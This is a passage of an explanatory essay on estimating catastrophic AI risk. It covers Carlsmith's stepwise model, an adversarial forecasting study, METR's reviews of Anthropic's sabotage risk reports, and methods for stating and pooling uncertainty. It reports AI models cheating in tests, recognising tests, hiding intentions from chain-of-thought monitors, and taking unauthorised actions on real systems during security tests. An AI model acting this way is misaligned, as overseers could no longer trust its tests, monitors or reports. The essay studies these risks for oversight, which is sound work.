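The overall figures don't show most of the disagreement. The superforecasters thought the first three steps were twice as likely as Carlsmith did (42% against 21%, multiplying the values in the table), but the last three about 50 times less likely (0.5% against 25%). Evidence that AI is advancing quickly would therefore do little to bring the two sides together. They would learn more from studying whether people could contain a system that had started to cause serious damage.

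Multiplying all six of the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, not 1%. The two figures don't have to match, because these are medians, but a fivefold difference is large enough that a reader should look at the individual forecasts.

Tarsney's total is close to Carlsmith's, but for partly different reasons. Tarsney was more optimistic about avoiding major failures, and he thought that if AI systems did take power, it might turn out that people should have given it to them. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Nearly all of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about steps 3 and 5. Thorstad's total is about one in five million, but if he accepted Carlsmith's 40% at each of those steps, it would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher.

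Nate Soares, who objected to using a chain of steps, put the risk above 77%. Ben Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed about 2%. He thought the long chain might have biased his answer downwards. The superforecasters' survey added a question asking whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

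The written exchanges sometimes showed more precisely than the numbers where people disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI much sooner than Carlsmith did, asked whether Carlsmith doubted that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. Both expected further improvement, but they disagreed about whether it would produce the kind of planning systems in Carlsmith's first step. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of such systems by 2030, compared with Carlsmith's 20%. He thought the gap made little difference to what anyone should do, while Carlsmith thought it could matter a lot.

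Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions. He also said that his estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower. That may be true, but nobody can check it unless he recorded beforehand what he expected the superforecasters to say.

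Prize contests can attract critics the organiser would not think to invite. In September 2022 the Future Fund announced the contest that Froolow entered and published its own estimate of the risk. The fund closed two months later, when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, so it never had to show whether an entry could change its estimate. A funder that publishes its estimate before asking for criticism lets everyone see whether the estimate changes. But if the funder also judges the entries, it is judging arguments against its own opinion, so it should appoint outside judges and announce in advance how large a change would earn each prize.

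### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on a joint study, usually with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Some readers had blamed the lack of agreement in its earlier Persuasion Tournament on too little contact between the two sides, or on experts who couldn't make a good case for the risk.

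For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected everyone in the worried group, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They also looked for people who would be good to work with.

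The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, along with other material about AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

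| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so there is no clear sign that they moved towards the worried group. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said the reason was the public and political response to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussions, which was a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability to AI takeovers that didn't count as existential catastrophes under the study's definition.

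The medians also don't show how much the estimates varied within each group. By the end, the sceptics' estimates ranged from one in a million to 2%, and the worried group's ranged from 2.4% to 55%. The highest sceptic's estimate was much closer to the lowest estimate in the worried group than to those of some fellow sceptics.

### How much a crux can narrow the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. They tested 33 of them with forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four with forecasts of about an hour each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how they would rate the risk if it did.

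Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes by how much people should expect to learn from them. A crux scored badly if the answer that would greatly change someone's opinion was very unlikely. They also calculated how much closer each crux would bring the views of a sceptic and a worried participant. In the made-up example that follows, the crux is whether safety testers will find a particular dangerous capability in an AI system by 2030.

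| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that testers find the capability | 80% | 20% | |
| Risk if they find it | 27% | 3% | 24 points |
| Risk if they don't | 17% | 0.5% | 16.5 points |

An observer who gives the testers a 50% chance of finding the capability should expect the gap to shrink from 24 points to about 20.

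This works only because the two people disagree about what the testers will find. If they gave the finding the same probability, and each person's answers were consistent, they couldn't expect the gap between their estimates to shrink. Each person's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that person's present estimate, so the expected gap is at least as large as the present one. A good crux therefore has to matter to both sides, and they have to make different predictions about it. Such cruxes may be hard to find if, as in the Persuasion Tournament, the two sides often agree about the near future.

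The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without it. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

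Other cruxes mattered mostly to one group. The worried group's estimates depended more on progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' estimates depended more on the development of lethal technologies and on demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Many popular debates, such as the one over AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were not strong cruxes for either group.

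The effects of several cruxes can't simply be added together. If METR finds a system that seeks power, AI is probably also more likely to be able to write and deploy new AI systems by itself, and the researchers didn't ask how closely such events were linked. Cruxes are also hard to word precisely. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that one criterion in a question was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. Two forecasters might answer such a question differently only because they had different criteria in mind.

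### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The sides were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. It covered human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of these was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

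This doesn't show that time alone explains the disagreement, because the question also included less extreme outcomes. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. That is a ratio of 32, compared with more than 150 for existential catastrophe at the end of the study. But the gap in percentage points was larger, at 31 instead of 20. The two sides can therefore seem closer or further apart depending on whether people look at the ratio or the difference between their estimates.

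Timing still seems important to the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute says more research is needed on why the sceptics expect such a long delay.

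### Why the estimates barely moved

The two groups seem to have understood most of each other's arguments. In a survey after the project, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists were similar. Worried participants knew, for example, that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

One important exception was the argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. It came first on the worried group's list, but a reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of that group's case left it out. The sceptics' list began with the opposite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to become extinct. Soares's dispute with Carlsmith showed that choosing between these two structures can change an estimate enormously. A moderator could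 have asked both groups to estimate the risk each way.

The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the animals that became extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Nothing that happened in eight weeks could show which starting point was better. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

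Another reader thought the result should count against the worried group, because an argument that can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of complicated arguments about the future. The reader also thought the sceptics had less to lose by admitting a mistake, while people who work on AI safety could be biased because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. This is a fair reason for an outsider to give the high estimates less weight, but good records on questions about the next year or two are only limited evidence of judgment about 2100. Someone who suspects that sceptics rely too much on historical precedent also won't be surprised that they remained unconvinced.

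Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations generally. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participating scholars, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs and 24% reported none. Another 41% said it was complicated, including some who had learned when each side's theory held. Those scholars could often run experiments together, which nobody can do for human extinction.

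Rosenberg and colleagues' project still produced findings that policymakers could use. It identified at least one test result that would matter to both sides, and it showed that faster progress on many AI benchmarks probably wouldn't settle the dispute. It also found that some sceptics took even a small risk seriously. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

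### Faults to watch for

The gap between the groups partly results from how the researchers chose them. They recruited people with low and high estimates and left out those in between, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% don't show how opinion is spread among experts. The researchers also selected people for a cooperative manner, which may have excluded some of the most determined critics on either side.

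The reviewers may also share more sources than their job titles suggest. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, arranged the reviews of his report and paid for the 2023 study. Its staff recommended many of the worried participants and much of the sceptics' reading. None of this shows that the organisation influenced the answers, and it deserves credit for paying critics. But if the sceptics had become more worried, it would have been hard to tell whether they had been persuaded by several independent arguments or by several versions of the same one. An organiser can test for this by asking each reviewer which sources they relied on most, and by having the sceptics assign reading to the worried group as well.

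People can also mistake persuasion for accuracy. If both groups had moved to 5%, the study would have looked like a success, but 5% would have been no better tested than 0.12% or 20%. The participants might have moved because they found a better argument or because they grew tired of disagreeing with people they liked. Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience also changed its estimates without any new observations.

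One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. That is reasonable if the peers have seen something new. But if each person moves mainly because others have, a single piece of evidence can look like dozens of independent changes of mind. Anyone who reports a change of mind should therefore say what prompted it, so that reviewers can tell how much separate evidence there is.

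## Independent review of AI developers' risk reports

Some AI companies now publish their own judgments of how much catastrophic risk their systems pose, usually in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the Claude language models the company had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the company's internal review of that report, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The two judgments are compatible, because the report covers a few existing models and his estimate also covers everything that companies build over the next ten years.

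Nobody can recalculate a risk estimate like "very low", so an outside reviewer has to test the argument behind it. The reviewer lists the claims, identifies the assumption each one depends on, looks for evidence against those assumptions, and records how much confidence is left.

### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in some stated respect. Murray and colleagues point out that this evidence can include the results of a risk model, which follows the events that would lead to harm. A defeater is a fact that would make one of the safety case's reasons false or show that the evidence for it is worthless.

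Suppose a developer claims that its AI coding assistant won't sabotage the company's safety research in the next six months. It gives three reasons, any one of which would be enough.

| Reason | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant isn't capable of it | Tests show the best it can do | It deliberately does badly in tests |
| It has no tendency to do it | It behaves the same way in tests and in real work | It recognises tests and behaves better in them |
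| Monitoring would catch it | The monitor sees all its work | Most of its work bypasses the monitor |

A reviewer who gives each reason a 90% chance of being sound, and treats them as independent, gets a 0.1% chance that all three fail. The reviewer then learns that the assistant can often recognise a test. It could therefore hide both its abilities and its tendencies, which would make the first two reasons fail together. If the reviewer puts the chance of this at 20%, the chance that all three fail rises to 2.1%. If the monitor also turns out to see only a tenth of the assistant's work, the third reason gives almost no assurance, and the chance rises to about 21%.

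That 21% is the chance that the argument gives almost no support, not the chance of sabotage. An assistant might never sabotage anything even if nothing would stop it. The reviewer needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument gives almost no support, as with the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues discuss.

Other safety cases need every claim on a long list to be true. If there are 20 independent claims and a reviewer is 99% sure of each, the reviewer can be only 82% sure of the conclusion. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would have to be about 99.95% sure of each claim, and few people can tell the difference between 99% and 99.95%. Murray and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to putting numbers on safety cases, along with the doubtful assumption that the claims are independent.

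Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but thought the attempt could improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they ran the Delphi process with a language model instead of human experts, although agreement among characters played by one model is still weak evidence. They also propose a way to rank defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) by which to investigate first. This ranking may be more useful than an overall confidence figure, because it can be roughly right even when the numbers are wrong.

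### Checking a developer's answers

METR, the testing organisation named in the 2023 study's best crux, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report before publication. The report covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as an AI model poisoning its successors' training data. It relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4, the main AI model it covered: that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

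According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review and some unpublished test data. They also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer confirms or denies in writing. One assumption was that training hadn't penalised Opus 4 for mentioning deception or similar behaviour in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If it had, Opus 4 might have learned to leave bad intentions out of the text and still act on them. A harmless-looking chain of thought would then be much weaker evidence of good intentions.

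Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who read only the first draft could not have found this reason to doubt the claim.

Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to compare Anthropic's checklist answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one such employee by the time it finished the review. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier AI models.

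An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might be able to follow a simple bad aim without putting it into words, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss it. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. It also gave little weight to trials in which auditors had found faults that researchers planted in an AI model, because those faults were broad and easy to trigger. It asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

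### A right conclusion with weak support

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from a newer AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the rating but had two major objections to Anthropic's argument for it.

The first was that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise artificial tests, and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR had found 19 runs in its own tests in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's case on three of the report's eight routes to catastrophe relied on its assessment of how Opus 4.6 tended to behave, so METR considered that part of the case weaker. METR also recommended that Anthropic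 monitor close to 100% of the work done with its coding tool, instead of 10%.

METR dropped or downgraded some objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

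The second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic asked them what they had meant.

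Anthropic used the same survey in its first general Risk Report, published that month, to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found more problems with the survey. One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. The lowest answer on the form was "<50% chance", so the survey couldn't distinguish 15 people who thought the chance was 45% from 15 who thought it was 1%. Anthropic also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR suggested neutral wording, a larger sample, and letting people enter any percentage.

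Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR also thought this was the wrong thing to rule out, because an AI system that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously and create many of the same dangers.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk estimate if it had had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Although this is good news about Opus 4.6, it is a reason to worry about the method, because a company has no evidence from public use of its next AI model when it decides whether to release it.

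### Events that defeat an assumption

In its earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR also based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents. This is weak evidence against sabotage, because successful sabotage may go unnoticed. Its strength also depends on how hard anyone has looked for incidents. In 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that a report of none would be stronger evidence.

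In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment, which let the models reach the internet. The environment was wrongly assumed to be isolated. More tests of the models' abilities wouldn't necessarily have exposed the fault, because it was in the environment.

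Anthropic's search for incidents also relied on a mistaken assumption about which transcripts to include. It scanned about 141,000 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but later reported that it had missed some. It found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

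That incident happened before METR began its review, but Anthropic identified it only months after the review was finished. It doesn't contradict what METR wrote in its review, which concerned public use, or show that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. The request for transcripts was useful even before METR had read them.

Better isolation wouldn't have prevented every incident. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another AI model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which testers had deliberately given it access. The failed assumption was that the model would stay within its task.

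A similar failure affected safeguards against misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats over eleven months. Any argument that assumed the filters covered all use was wrong for that period, however well the filters worked when they were on. METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on biological and chemical weapons, so "reviewed by METR" didn't mean that METR had checked the whole document.

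After such an event, a reviewer should find every claim that relied on the failed assumption and lower confidence in each. The record of assumptions that Jackson and colleagues recommend would make this much faster. Slightly lowering the overall rating instead could reduce confidence too much in claims that never depended on the assumption and too little in those that did.

### What "very low" and "low" convey

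In April 2026 Anthropic described the overall risk from an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Earlier models had also been labelled "very low". If that label meant anything from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the risk could rise a hundredfold without changing the label, but a much smaller rise could change it if the risk was already near the upper limit.

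In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems. The change of label could therefore mean that the company thinks harm is more likely, which would call for stronger safeguards, or that it trusts its own argument less, which would call for better evidence.

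Reviewers also use "low" and "very low" loosely. METR's 2025 review called the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text, though "very low" referred only to use inside Anthropic. Less than a year later, news outlets reported on a change from one phrase to the other.

### When outside review is compulsory

Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for developers to assess large-scale risks but largely leave the methods undefined. Much of the detail therefore comes from company policies. Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

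The July 2026 version requires outside review only when both the report covers an AI model that Anthropic has concluded can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) decides whether the public version leaves out that much.

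Under the first condition, if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, that mistake also removes the requirement for an outside review that might have caught it. METR found the survey of 16 employees inadequate on this same subject.

The Trust can request a review at any time. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it hadn't done so for the August report, and the commentary urges it to request one next time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports a welcome gain in transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting.

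Even a compulsory review doesn't bind Anthropic, because its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside party must check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

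### What an invited reviewer can establish

A reviewer given access by the developer can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the public version omits anything important. METR thought, for example, that publishing the five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report wouldn't have helped readers much. But a reviewer can't be sure of having seen everything. The assurance checklist reduces this problem by requiring the developer to make specific statements. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic staff read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

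The policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from acting as reviewers, as well as individuals with a financial interest or close personal ties there. It also says reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Reviewers may still have a reason to be gentle if they want the company to invite them back. METR did say that the evidence in the February report was inadequate, which is some sign that it was willing to be blunt.

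Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. METR reports that it reworded one minor point in the first to protect confidential information and that the second had no redactions. It wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them. Under the July policy, reviewers in the formal process will be free to publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

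METR was also free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared. Otherwise, a developer could secretly commission several reviews and publish only the best one. Suppose a sound report has a 90% chance of a favourable review and an unsound one has a 30% chance. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the report is sound should become 75% confident after a favourable review from the only reviewer. If the developer secretly asked three independent reviewers and published only a favourable result, the reader should be only about 60% confident. To tell these situations apart, readers need to know who agreed to review a report before they know what the reviewers found.

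## Stating how uncertain an estimate is

An analyst who has tested an estimate has to tell readers how far to trust it. Words such as "very low" are vague, but a single percentage can also leave out most of what the tests found. For example, readers who see only Carlsmith's 5.1% can't tell that lowering or raising each of his values by ten percentage points could change it to 1.6% or 12.7%.

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) found that probability is still the main way to represent uncertainty, and that analysts often choose a method without explaining why. For AI risk, the main options are a single probability, a distribution over the probability, a set of probabilities, and Lohn's pair of Belief and Plausibility.

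### The same opinion in four forms

The earlier Bayesian network gave a 48% risk of catastrophe if alignment is hard and a 2% risk if it is easy. An analyst can report this in four ways, depending partly on whether they are willing to say how likely each case is.

| Form | Report | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 25% | The odds at which the person would bet |
| Distribution | 48% or 2%, equally likely | The possible values and how likely each one is |
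| Set of probabilities | 48% or 2% | The values that the evidence doesn't rule out |
| Belief and Plausibility | 0.02 and 0.48 | How much the evidence supports catastrophe, and how much it leaves open |

A single probability is the easiest form of estimate to elicit, since the analyst only has to ask for it, preferably both as a percentage and as odds. But, as with the die, a reader can't tell from the number alone how much the person who gave it knows, or whether a year of research might change it to 2% or 48%.

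To elicit a distribution, the analyst can ask which unknown fact would change the person's estimate most, how likely each possible answer is, and what their estimate would be in each case. Asking for a smooth curve is quicker but can produce nonsense. A bell curve centred on 25% would put most of its weight on values that this person thinks are wrong. Lohn similarly objects that distributions impose a structure analysts can rarely justify.

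A set of probabilities is often an interval, such as 5% to 30%. Analysts traditionally elicit one by asking for the most someone would pay for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, and the least they would sell it for. Someone who would pay up to $5 and sell for $30 or more has an interval of 5% to 30%. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so the analyst may have to ask instead for the lowest and highest probabilities that the person could defend to a well-informed critic.

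In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) points out that intervals are paradoxical because they imply that someone who can't know a quantity's value can still know its exact limits. Readers may also assume that the middle of the interval is the most likely value, although an interval doesn't indicate which values are more likely.

Intervals can also be too wide to use. Abrahamsson calculated the ammonia concentration 300 metres downwind of a leaking storage tank. In one type of weather, the interval ran from 1,878 to 45,273 milligrams per cubic metre. A Monte Carlo simulation of the same leak gave a 95% chance that the concentration would be below 12,110. The top of the interval was nearly four times that figure because it was calculated with every input at its worst value. But the simulation treated the inputs as independent, which could have made its range too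 narrow.

A set can preserve links between estimates that separate intervals lose. In the earlier comparison of safety measures, audits cut the risk from 2% to 1% in one model and from 30% to 18% in the other. Written as intervals, the risk is 2% to 30% without audits and 1% to 18% with them. Because these intervals overlap, a reader might think that audits could increase the risk, although they reduce it in both models. The analyst should therefore report each model's estimates with and without audits as a pair.

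Lohn recommends estimating Belief and Plausibility by asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Belief is the first answer, and Plausibility is one minus the second. A danger with no evidence for or against it therefore has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. Readers can easily mistake a low Belief for a low probability. They can also mistake a high Plausibility for a warning, when it may only mean that nobody has studied the question.

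Sometimes an analyst can't give a meaningful distribution or even a range. Kutej and Rass reserve the word "ignorance" for these cases. The probability of doom may be one of them, because of the unknown survival stories that worried Grossi. His alternative is to give a conditional number, such as 6.25% if the four known safeguards are the only ones. A policymaker learns less from this number but can see what the analyst has assumed.

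### How much detail a decision needs

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, describes six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty. The table follows Abrahamsson's account of them.

| Level | What the analyst reports | When that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | The remedy is cheap, or the policy is to accept no risk |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | Knowing the worst case settles the decision |
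| 2 | The worst loss that is reasonably likely | Engineers need a standard to design for, such as a severe building fire |
| 3 | A best estimate | Someone is comparing costs with benefits |
| 4 | One curve showing the chance of losing at least any given amount | The total uncertainty matters, but its source doesn't |
| 5 | Several such curves, one for each possible state of knowledge | Someone has to decide whether to reduce the uncertainty first |

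Level 1, which considers only the worst case, is little help with existential risks because their worst case is always the permanent loss of everything. Level 2 compares plausible maximums, which can put risks in the wrong order. For example, it rates a risk with a plausible maximum of 40% and an average of 2% as worse than one with a maximum of 20% and an average of 10%.

The earlier example of three linked steps shows how the top three levels differ. At level 3, the analyst multiplies the best estimates, 0.5 for each step, and gets 12.5%. At level 4, the analyst includes the link between the steps and gets 36.5%. At level 5, the analyst reports that the risk is either 0.1% or 72.9%, with equal probability. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a level 5 report is a distribution over the event's probability.

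Touzet and colleagues urge analysts to aim for the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI. Paté-Cornell warns that a full analysis can be complex and costly, and asks when it is justified. A full analysis is easiest to justify when a decision-maker can delay the decision or pay for research, because level 5 shows what they might learn. Someone who has to decide today and is willing to act on average outcomes needs only the level 4 figure.

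### Pooling 0.1% and 25%

Reporting one number for several people requires combining, or pooling, their probabilities. The medians for the sceptical and worried groups at the start of the 2023 study were 0.1% and 25%. Their arithmetic mean is 12.6%. To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst writes the two estimates as odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, multiplies them to get 1 to 2,997, and takes the square root, which is about 1 to 55. This gives a probability of 1.8%, a seventh of the arithmetic mean.

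As in the bet on two coins, the arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the two groups is correct but can't tell which. It also keeps totals consistent. If several people estimate the chances of extinction from AI and from nuclear war, the averages for the two causes add up to the average of their totals. The geometric mean doesn't guarantee this.

But the arithmetic mean barely reflects how sceptical the sceptics are. If they had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would fall only from 12.55% to 12.5%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%. The geometric mean makes better use of the sceptics' answers if they can really tell those two probabilities apart. If they can't, a meaningless difference between answers can change the pooled estimate thirtyfold, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

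The geometric mean of odds, a form of logarithmic pooling, has another advantage, called external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees on what a new piece of evidence means, pooling their estimates and then updating gives the same result as updating each estimate and then pooling. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Everyone multiplies their odds by ten, which also multiplies the geometric mean by ten.

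| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 59% | 39% |

This problem with the arithmetic mean arises only if the analyst keeps the weights equal whatever happens. The worried group thought the discovery was about three times as likely as the sceptics did, so it should gain weight once the discovery is made. If the analyst starts with equal weights and adjusts them in this way, updating first also gives 59%.

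Neither average is a good summary of two groups chosen for their opposed views. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) repeats an earlier report's advice to disclose scientific disagreements and say how certain the estimates are. An analyst who needs one number should therefore publish it with the original estimates and the pooling method.

### Two experts at 15% and 20%

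An average always lies between the estimates that go into it. Averaging suits estimates from people who have read the same evidence and judged it differently. But if two people have separate evidence that points the same way, their combined estimate should be more extreme than either person's own. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom)* covers both cases, using rules from evidence theory for the second.

He represents each expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is support for catastrophe, N is support for no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. For the die with three hidden sides, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

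Not knowing whether a claim is true is different from having evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the accusation gives 80% support for the person's guilt. The other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, and worthless testimony is not evidence of innocence.

Lohn's main example has two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each entry in one triplet by each entry in the other. Three of the products support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 from both experts, 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 from only the first, and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 from only the second. Belief is their sum, 0.32. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

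If the experts instead meant that the remaining 85% and 80% were evidence against catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other supports no catastrophe. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 0.71 so that they add up to one. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

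| What the experts meant by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
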